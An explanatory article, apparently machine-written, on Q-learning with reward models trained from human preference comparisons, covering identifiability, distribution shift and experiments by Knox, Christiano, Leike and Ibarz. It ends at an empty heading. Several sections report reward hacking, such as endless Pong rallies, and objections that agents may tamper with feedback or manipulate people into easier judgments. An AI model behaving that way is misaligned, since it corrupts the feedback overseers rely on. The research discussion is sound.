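# Q-learning with reward models trained on human preferences

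## Q-learning, preference comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the most popular reinforcement learning methods. It estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

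Standard Q-learning requires someone to specify the reward. This is easy for a board game, where a win can count as one and a loss as zero. It is hard for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used those two tasks to motivate a different approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short videos of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. Such a network is called a reward model, and its output is used as the reward.

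An agent that combines Q-learning with a reward model trained on human preferences maximises an estimate of what people want. How well it serves them depends on how accurate the estimate is and how maximising it affects its errors.

### Q-values and the Q-learning update

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as its square in a maze or the last few screen images of a video game. An action is a move available to the agent in that state. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for every action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative.

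The agent aims for a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts as about 0.35 now.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. In Q-learning, that policy is the optimal one. As Watkins and Dayan (1992) explain in *Q-Learning*, an agent that knows these Q-values can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, without planning or a model of its environment.

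The agent has to learn the Q-values from experience. Suppose it takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. It first works out a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as far as the agent can tell:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The Q-learning update then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

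$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl(\text{target} - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

The step size η controls how far a single experience moves the estimate.

If the current Q-value estimate is 1, the reward from the reward model is 0.5, the best next Q-value is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, then the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. The target is 1.3 above the current estimate. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate half of that distance, to 1.65. Only 0.5 of the target came from the reward, and the other 1.8 came from another estimate. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping, and it explains much of the method's power and fragility.

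Q-learning updates carry reward backwards, as a corridor example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. The corridor has three ordinary squares and a goal at the bottom that gives a reward of 1 on entry. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size is 1, and all estimates start at zero. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal by chance, and the value of moving down from the third square becomes 1. The value of moving down from the second square becomes 0.9 in the second episode, and the value of moving down from the first becomes 0.81 in the third. An error in the reward would spread backwards in the same way.

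The update uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn about good behaviour from the experience of an older policy, a poor one, or another system. In practice, agents explore by usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally a random one.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The proof requires a table with a separate entry for every state and action, every action to be tried infinitely often in every state, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the average reward for an action in a state stays fixed, which does not hold while the reward model is still being trained.

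### Deep Q-networks and the bias of the maximum

A video game has too many possible screens for a table to hold an entry for each one, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one Q-value per action. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target.

This substitution can make learning unstable. Each change to the network alters its estimates for many states at once, including the estimates used in the targets, so the targets shift during training. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the correct value of every state is also zero. Yet when an off-policy learner bootstraps with a simple linear function, its parameters grow without limit.

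DQN contains two partial remedies. The first is a replay buffer, which stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). The network trains on random samples from the buffer, so it learns from each transition many times and successive training examples are less alike. The second is a target network, a frozen copy of the Q-network that is refreshed only occasionally. It supplies the next-state values in the targets, so each transition's target stays fixed between updates.

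Neither remedy removes the bias in the update itself. If ten actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the estimates are correct on average, but the largest is on average 0.82 too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the general formula for *m* actions, (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1). It also proves that the bias can arise without random errors. If all *m* actions have the same true value, and the errors sum to zero across actions but have a mean square of *C*, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)).

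The overestimation varies from state to state and bootstrapping spreads it, so the agent misjudges which states are better than others. If every value rose by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. On six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted reward that the trained agents actually collected. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games they were extremely high, and scores fell as the overestimation set in.

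Double DQN reduces overestimation by having one network pick the best next action and the other estimate its value, so an overestimate by the first is less likely to recur in the second. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. A learned reward can introduce another error. If the reward model overrates an action, both networks train on the same inflated reward, and separating selection from evaluation does not correct it.

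### Turning comparisons into a reward

In each comparison, a person judges two short clips of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used clips that lasted one to two seconds. The person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data.

Q-learning needs a number for every step, and a comparison yields one verdict on a whole clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that each step has a hidden reward, and that the person's chance of preferring a clip depends on the rewards summed over it:

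$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the sums of predicted reward over the two clips. The probability is 0.5 when the sums are equal, 0.73 when *R*₁ is 2 and *R*₂ is 1, and approaches 1 as *R*₁ − *R*₂ grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference in points between two players to predict who wins.

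To train the network, one adjusts its parameters until the probabilities fit the recorded answers. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\,\mu_1 \log P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) + \mu_2 \log P(\text{clip 2 preferred})\right]$$

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the reverse if clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the clip with the higher sum adds 0.31 to the loss. One who picks the other adds 1.31, and training then pushes the two sums closer together or reverses them. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences.

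People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, with either option equally likely. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95. Without such an allowance, one careless answer on a pair where one option is clearly better could badly distort the fit.

The model can also misdescribe people's choices in ways that allowing for slips doesn't fix. Suppose people favour A over B, and B over C, each with odds of *e* to 1. Rewards that explain both preferences must put A two units above C, which implies odds of *e*² to 1 for A over C. If people's actual odds differ, no assignment of rewards fits all three pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that such inconsistent cycles are normal when people's attention varies from one comparison to the next. The standard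 fit still produces a reward, but that reward can rank options in the opposite order from the one people would give on reflection.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the total rewards of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so the difference between them and the predicted preference probabilities don't change. Comparisons between such clips therefore can't determine the added constant, no matter how many are collected.

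The effect on Q-learning of adding a constant *b* to every reward depends on the task. If the task never ends, every Q-value rises by *b*/(1 − γ), and the best action stays the same. If the agent's choices affect when an episode ends, the constant can reverse which behavior is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which each step earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A direct route of three steps earns −3 and a detour of ten steps earns −10, so the direct route is better. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes these totals to 3 and 10. The agent then does best by never reaching the goal, although both reward functions agree with every comparison. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their own experiments.

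Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, in which adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. When a simulated robot fell over, for instance, it incurred a penalty and carried on, whereas the original task would have ended. They also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero by convention, since the preference data does not determine the average.

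Adding a constant to every reward can change how the agent learns even when it doesn't change the best policy. A new Q-network usually outputs values near zero. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises all the true Q-values by 10, so the estimates for actions the agent has tried rise while those for untried actions stay low, and the agent keeps repeating what it has tried. Subtracting 1 has the opposite effect and makes the agent explore. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that such a shift is equivalent to changing the Q-network's initial values. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a standard exploration bonus for rarely visited states did.

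Doubling all the rewards in the earlier example makes the sums 4 and 2, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Scale matters here only because the formula assumes a fixed level of consistency in people's choices. A fuller version multiplies the difference in sums by a consistency parameter β. Halving β while doubling the rewards leaves the probability at 0.73. Nobody knows the right β for a real person, so a large gap in learned reward may reflect a strong preference or just consistent choices.

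Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data can determine about rewards. If people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry form exactly and their strength is known, comparisons of clips of every length determine the scale of the rewards. Perfectly consistent answers contain less information, because any positive multiple of the reward fits them equally well. Training on such answers also has no natural stopping point. For example, doubling the rewards can cut the loss on a correctly predicted pair from 0.31 to 0.13, and doubling them again cuts it further. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large network weights.

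Error-free comparisons can also leave the spacing between rewards unknown, and that spacing can determine which action is best. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better because its Q-value is 0.5. A reward model that assigns the win 9 instead of 11 still ranks the three outcomes correctly, so it agrees with every error-free comparison, but it gives the gamble a Q-value of −0.5, below that of the safe action.

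Although multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the order of the Q-values unchanged, scale matters to a Q-learner in practice because the size of the targets affects how a neural network trains. The original DQN clipped rewards for this reason, so a ghost worth 1,600 points in *Ms. Pac-Man* counted as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) notes that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behaviour, and proposes rescaling the targets automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) tested fixed rescaling on DDPG, which learns a Q-function for continuous actions. The effects were often large but followed no consistent pattern across tasks. Scale also matters when the learned reward is added to another term whose size is set separately, such as a bonus or penalty.

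Rewards are also ambiguous between groups of situations that no comparison connects. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between items linked by a chain of comparisons. If people compared walking clips only with each other and swimming clips only with each other, the data don't determine how high the rewards in one group are relative to the other. Q-learning still adds up rewards across both groups and compares the totals.

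### The training loop

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure. A version with a deep Q-network works as follows.

1. The agent acts, mostly taking the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one, and stores each transition in the replay buffer.
2. The program cuts clips from the stored behaviour and shows pairs of them to a person, who says which is better.
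3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The Q-network trains on samples from the replay buffer, with the reward model's predictions as rewards.
5. The agent acts with its new Q-values, and the cycle begins again.

In many experiments, a program does the second step instead of a person. It answers from a true reward that the experimenters know but the agent never sees. These synthetic labels are cheap, let researchers measure how well the agent does on the real goal, and tend to be far more consistent than human answers.

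Acting, comparing and fitting need not strictly alternate. Christiano and colleagues ran them in parallel and asked for fewer comparisons as training went on. When the number of training steps had doubled, the rate of comparisons had fallen by about half. This schedule gave the reward model a decent start and left some human effort for the new situations that the agent reached later.

Q-learning is harder when the reward keeps changing as the reward model is updated. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend step sizes that do not shrink to zero, so that the agent can adapt, although Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires them to shrink to zero. Rewards stored in the replay buffer can also become outdated when the reward model's predictions change. Recomputing them with the newest model, known as relabelling, corrects this.

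### Three families of agents

Research on learned rewards draws on agents of several types, and results do not always carry over from one type to another.

Pure Q-learning, as in DQN, has no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. This works when the agent can check every action, as with the buttons of a game controller. It can't do that for a robot arm with continuous motor commands, because there are infinitely many possible actions.

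Actor-critic methods with a learned Q-function, such as DDPG, TD3 and SAC, avoid this problem by training a second network, the actor, to propose actions that the Q-function (the critic) rates highly. Like DQN, they learn off-policy from a replay buffer and are vulnerable to stale rewards and inflated values. Most work on simulated robots that is described as Q-learning actually uses these methods.

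Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected. They usually learn only from fresh experience, which requires more data but avoids reusing old rewards that may be out of date. Despite its name, A2C (advantage actor-critic) belongs in this group because its critic estimates the value of states, not actions. Christiano and colleagues chose A2C for Atari games and another policy gradient method, TRPO, for robots because they wanted methods that would tolerate a changing reward. The best-known demonstration of learning from comparisons therefore did not use Q-learning. Its findings about people, clips and reward models apply to any agent that uses such a reward, but its stability may not carry over to an agent that bootstraps from a replay buffer.

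### Distribution shift

A reward model is reliable only in situations that resemble those in the comparisons it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. With learned rewards, it can arise in three ways, which need different remedies.

As the agent's Q-values improve, it reaches states that appeared in no early clip, especially states where the predicted reward is high, including those where the reward model overestimates it. Christiano and colleagues saw the result when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. On *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. Behaviour that earns a high learned reward but does badly on the true one is called reward hacking. The natural remedy is to collect new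 comparisons of the agent's current behaviour, which the training loop does for as long as people keep answering.

A new learner can cause a distribution shift without having optimised anything. Suppose that engineers freeze a finished reward model and train another agent on it from scratch, a procedure known as a relearning test. At first the new agent acts poorly and visits states that a competent agent would rarely reach. If most of the comparisons came from a competent agent, the reward model has had little training data from those states, and its errors there affect the new agent's first Q-values and therefore which states it visits next. Christiano and colleagues addressed a related risk, that an untrained reward model would lead a new agent into a bad policy from which it never recovered. In their Atari experiments, they trained the reward model on an initial batch of comparisons before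 the agent started to learn. This helps the first agent, but a second agent faces a reward model that has had plenty of training, possibly on the wrong situations, and no new comparisons will correct it because it is frozen.

The environment may also change, for instance when a robot moves from a simulator to a real floor. If the simulated robot never slipped, no clip showed a slip, and the reward for slipping depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons of clips give no information about the reward for transitions that were impossible during training.

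The gap is wider for a reward inferred from Q-values or from observed behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal chances, and both have a true reward of 1. An inferred reward of 3 for A and −1 for B gives the same average and hence the same Q-values. In a new environment where the action always leads to B, the inferred reward is −1 but the true reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues showed that, when rewards may depend on the outcome of an action, such an inferred reward can take any value wherever the new environment responds differently. Even with a correct reward, the agent would have to relearn its Q-values, because the old ones sum rewards along the paths that the old environment made likely.

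## 2009 to 2018: why the reward came to be learned from people

Before researchers fitted rewards to comparisons, some had people score an agent's actions directly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve of what it just did and another to disapprove. These key presses are the agent's only reward. The program fits a model that predicts the score of each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

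### Scoring actions as they happen

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could score each placement. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to score single actions, so the program spread the score from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the trainer pressed no key, the program left the model unchanged, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

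The agent didn't need random exploration. Disapproval lowered an action's predicted score until another action overtook it, and the agent then tried that one.

Human scores made Tetris agents learn quickly but did not make their final policies especially good. Nine people trained agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this with SARSA(λ), which reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. SARSA(λ) is a close relative of Q-learning, but its targets use the value of the action the agent actually takes next rather than that of the best action. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

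### Why the scores behave like Q-values

A good Mountain Car trainer approves when the car reverses away from the goal to gain speed. The trainer's score already accounts for later consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up future scores. TAMER in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0, which makes the predicted score the Q-value. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) described human reward as closer to a noisy Q-value than to an ordinary reward. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, a later system, COACH, instead treats the scores as judgments relative to the agent's current policy, so a trainer can praise a beginner for an action that would earn an expert no praise.

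An agent that sums such scores over time can perform very badly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) took reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers and used SARSA(λ) to maximise the predicted reward at different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car failing to reach the goal within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.

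The cause was that trainers tended to give more positive than negative reward, as 45 of 46 had in earlier Tetris and Mountain Car experiments. An agent can then collect reward indefinitely by repeating a loop of states whose total reward is positive, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward. At γ = 0.99, a loop that gives 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50, which may be more than the agent can get by reaching the goal. This is the problem of the undetermined constant again, caused here by people's habit of giving mostly positive reward.

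The 19 trainers had worked with agents that ignored future reward, and they might have scored other agents differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new people to train agents in a 30-square grid, and each agent used the discount factor γ under test during training. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward.

The problem largely disappeared when reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, because the task then never ended and looking ahead became useful. Of 19 agents that had learned the route at γ = 0.99, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten squares off the route, and nine found a way round when the experimenters blocked the route. No agent with γ below 0.9 got round the block. Unlike the agents with low γ, those with high γ had learned something about the goal and not only the route.

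This success depended on a planner that used a model of how the grid worked and updated every square about 40 times between actions. Knox and Stone also tried a planner that mostly updated squares near the agent, a bias that Q-learning shares. Because the scores were mostly positive, familiar squares gained value while unvisited ones stayed at zero, so the agent lingered where it had already been. It took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 when it used the full planner.

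### Combining scores with a coded reward

When a task already has a coded reward, human scores can speed up learning without defining the goal. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of adding a trained TAMER model to SARSA(λ). Each agent ran for 500 episodes of Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1.

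The best method added the predicted human score to the Q-value only when the agent chose an action, and left the Q-value update unchanged. The weight on that score shrank by 2% after each episode. Adding the score to the reward also helped, but less. SARSA(λ) alone, in its better configuration, still averaged −98.8 per episode after 1,000 episodes. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes also beat that average.

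In 2012, Knox and Stone repeated the comparison on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Using the score to guide the choice of action again worked best, while adding it to the reward made no significant difference, even at the best weight they tried. Both tasks are small, and one of the researchers trained the model for the pole task. Still, the results fit the view that a trainer's score is mainly advice about what to do now.

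### From scores to comparisons

Scores also have to stay consistent over time. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same behaviour gets a lower score. Comparisons avoid this problem because the person only has to say which of two behaviours is better.

Kaufmann et al. credit Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. with independently introducing reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. In follow-up work, Akrour et al. asked people to compare whole attempts at a task and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, which was workable for small problems. Wilson et al. (2012) switched to short segments of behaviour, but had a program compare them using the paper's own statistical model. They assumed that the reward measured closeness to an unknown target policy.

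Christiano and colleagues adopted the short segments and replaced the hand-written features with a neural network. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time.

### Learning robot tasks and Atari games from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and showed them pairs of clips to compare. Each answer typically took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The reward was the average output of several reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the answers. The program selected the pairs on which these models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

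On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. Contractors were asked to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

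The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Agents trained on synthetic labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but never caught up on *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as those trained on synthetic labels, or slightly worse. On *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game *Enduro*, it did better than an agent trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

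The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. With 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. A different simulated robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximised that part, as in the endless *Pong* rallies. The labels in this test were synthetic, so human error can't explain the failure.

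### The case for learned rewards as a route to alignment

Christiano and colleagues hoped that communicating people's actual goals to agents would ease concerns about misalignment. Leike, Krueger and colleagues developed this hope into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). To create agents that behave as the user intends, they proposed splitting the problem in two. A reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

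Leike and colleagues begin their case with the idea that judging is often easier than doing. Few people could steer a jointed robot through a backflip or write a formula for one, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. The researchers compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can be very hard even though checking a proposed trip is quick.

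If people only have to judge outcomes, the agent can also surpass its teacher. An agent that imitates a person perfectly is only as good as that person, and TAMER-style scores have a similar limit because the trainer must already know which actions lead to good results. When the user judges outcomes, the agent has to discover which actions produce good ones, and it may find some that the user would never have considered. Leike and colleagues' example is move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. AlphaGo had an exact definition of winning, though, so the example illustrates the ambition but isn't evidence that a learned reward can achieve it.

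Keeping the goal in a separate reward model also lets engineers test that model on judgments it wasn't trained on, correct it with new feedback, and later pair it with a more capable agent. If the agent misbehaves, they can check whether the reward or the learning was at fault. This is harder with a network of Q-values, because each value combines what is desirable with what the agent expects to happen. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are mostly black boxes, so inspecting a reward model mainly means testing its predictions.

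They also give a short proof that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. This reward function rewards the agent only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. The proof doesn't show that a network could represent such a function or learn it from people.

### What the case assumes

One of the two assumptions Leike and colleagues state is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most people can understand what others want, and because models have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

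The other is that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. This fails for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. People also struggle to judge machine code, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem may take years to appear. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. To judge a novel, for instance, the user might have one agent summarise the plot and another check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next.

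The case needs more than these two assumptions. The reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, because a robot should learn not to injure people without first injuring someone. Users have to keep giving feedback during training, because agents learn to exploit errors in a reward model that is no longer updated. Leike and colleagues call the exploitation of reward model errors "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". The agent also must not tamper with the feedback or with the code that computes the reward.

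Kaufmann and colleagues describe two later objections, that an agent may manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or may exploit mistakes in their judgment. These problems are harder to fix than ordinary prediction errors, because if people consistently prefer behaviour that only looks good, collecting more comparisons makes the reward model better at predicting that mistaken preference. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

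### The moving-reward objection to Q-learning

The choice of learning algorithm matters because even a perfect reward model is of little use if the agent can't learn to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because their reward kept changing. They didn't explain what would go wrong with Q-learning, but the problem may be that it relies on rewards and estimates from before the reward changed.

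Suppose a reward model gives an agent 1 per step for standing still, and γ is 0.99. The Q-value of standing still approaches 100. New comparisons then lower the reward to 0.1, so the correct Q-value is 10. If the replay buffer still holds the old reward, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the correction has no effect on the Q-value. With the new reward, the target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.1, because the estimate of the next state's value still reflects the old reward. Even if every update moves the estimate all the way to its target, the Q-value is about 43 after 100 updates.

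The planner in Knox and Stone's grid avoided this delay by recalculating all its values within a few steps of any change in the human reward. That is feasible with 30 squares and a known map, but not with the screens of an Atari game. Policy gradient methods avoid much of the problem because they learn from fresh experience. But one of them, TRPO, can still explore too little when the reward changes, so Christiano and colleagues had to adjust how strongly it favoured varied actions on the robot tasks.

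Their choice was a reasonable precaution, but they didn't test Q-learning on a learned reward. Other researchers combined deep Q-learning with a learned reward in late 2018, and a 2021 method dealt with outdated rewards by relabelling stored experience.

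## Late 2018: deep Q-learning on a learned reward in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on a reward model in nine Atari games. Three of the six researchers had worked on the policy gradient experiments a year earlier, and the team reused the clip comparisons and reward network design. They replaced the policy gradient agent with a Q-learning agent and first trained it on recordings of a person playing each game.

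Recordings of a competent player addressed two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so its clips look alike and a person can teach it little by comparing them. Comparisons also provide little information, which Ibarz and colleagues put at a few hundred bits per hour of human time. The recordings show the agent where to go, and comparisons let it become better than the recorded player.

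### Learning Q-values from demonstrations

Because Q-learning is off-policy, it can learn from a human player's transitions as well as the agent's own. But simply adding the recordings to the replay buffer and running the usual updates works badly, as Hester, Vecerik and colleagues explained in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). The player took only one action at each moment, so the recordings contain little evidence about the alternatives, and the network's values for those are arbitrary. The maximum in the update often selects one of these values, and bootstrapping then spreads it to the estimates for other states.

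Their method, known as DQfD, adds a term that holds those values down. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agent with a version of it, whose loss has three parts:

$$J(Q) = J_{DQ}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q)$$

The double Q-loss, *J*_DQ, is the squared gap between an estimate and its target, with the reward model's prediction r̂ in place of a game reward:

$$J_{DQ}(Q) = \bigl(\hat r(s) + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{*}; \theta') - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

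As in Double DQN, the current network (with parameters θ) picked the best next action *a*\*, and the target network (θ′) estimated its value. The agent's targets added up three steps of predicted reward before bootstrapping, so rewards affected the value estimates of earlier states sooner. The agent sampled transitions with large errors more often.

The margin loss, *J*_E, applies only to the recordings:

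$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\bigl[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\bigr] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here *a*_E is the player's action, and the margin ℓ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the player's action has a value of 2 and the best alternative has a value of 1.5. The loss is then (1.5 + 1) − 2 = 0.5. It reaches zero only when every alternative's value is at least 1 below that of the player's action. This makes the agent imitate the player and keeps it from assigning high values to untried actions.

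The last term, *J*_L2, penalises large network weights to keep the network from overfitting to a small set of recordings. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ scale the second and third terms.

Hester and colleagues had tested DQfD with the true game rewards. Over the first million steps, it beat the same kind of agent trained without recordings in 41 of 42 games, and it eventually outscored the best recording in 14. When they trained the agent without the margin loss on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Q\*bert*, it started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

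### The training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the game rewards with a reward model and trained the two networks in alternation.

1. The Q-network trains on the recordings for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the agent mostly learns to imitate.
2. The agent plays, and the program cuts 500 pairs of clips from its games. Each clip lasts 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds.
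3. An annotator compares the clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
4. The Q-network trains on the recordings for another 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the trained reward model.
5. The agent plays and learns for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then compares clips from this play, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million agent steps in all.

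The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Even under the full schedule, the annotator saw at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. Making all 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours at the researchers' estimate of 750 an hour. The recordings took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

In some runs, the program also generated comparisons from the recordings. It paired each of the agent's first clips with a random clip of the human player and marked the player's clip as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without anyone having to label them.

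The researchers hid the true reward from the agent by blacking out the on-screen score and withholding the signals for a lost life and the end of a game. Most runs used synthetic labels, and each synthetic condition had three runs. Contractors supplied labels in only one setup, which used recordings but no automatic comparisons and was run with 6,800 and 3,400 labels.

### Rescaling the rewards and computing them afresh

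Every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the clips in the comparisons. They found the value of 0.05 by experiment and described it as important for stable training.

The margin loss may be one reason why such a small standard deviation worked. Its margin of 1 is measured in the same units as Q-values. With γ = 0.99, a reward of one standard deviation at every step adds up to a Q-value of 5 if the standard deviation is 0.05, but to 100 if it is 1. At the larger scale, a margin of 1 would hardly separate the player's action from the alternatives.

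The agent's replay buffer stored transitions without rewards, and the current reward model computed the rewards each time the program drew a batch. The buffer held the agent's last million steps, or ten rounds of play, so stored rewards would have come from about ten different versions of the reward model.

Even when the rewards are up to date, the targets still contain outdated Q-values. In the earlier example of an agent rewarded for standing still, these took more than 100 updates to correct. The target network in these experiments was refreshed every 8,000 steps, so 100 refreshes would take 800,000 steps, less than 2% of the run. The three-step targets shorten the delay further. A Q-learning agent can evidently tolerate a changing reward if the reward changes slowly compared with the length of training.

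### Scores with synthetic labels

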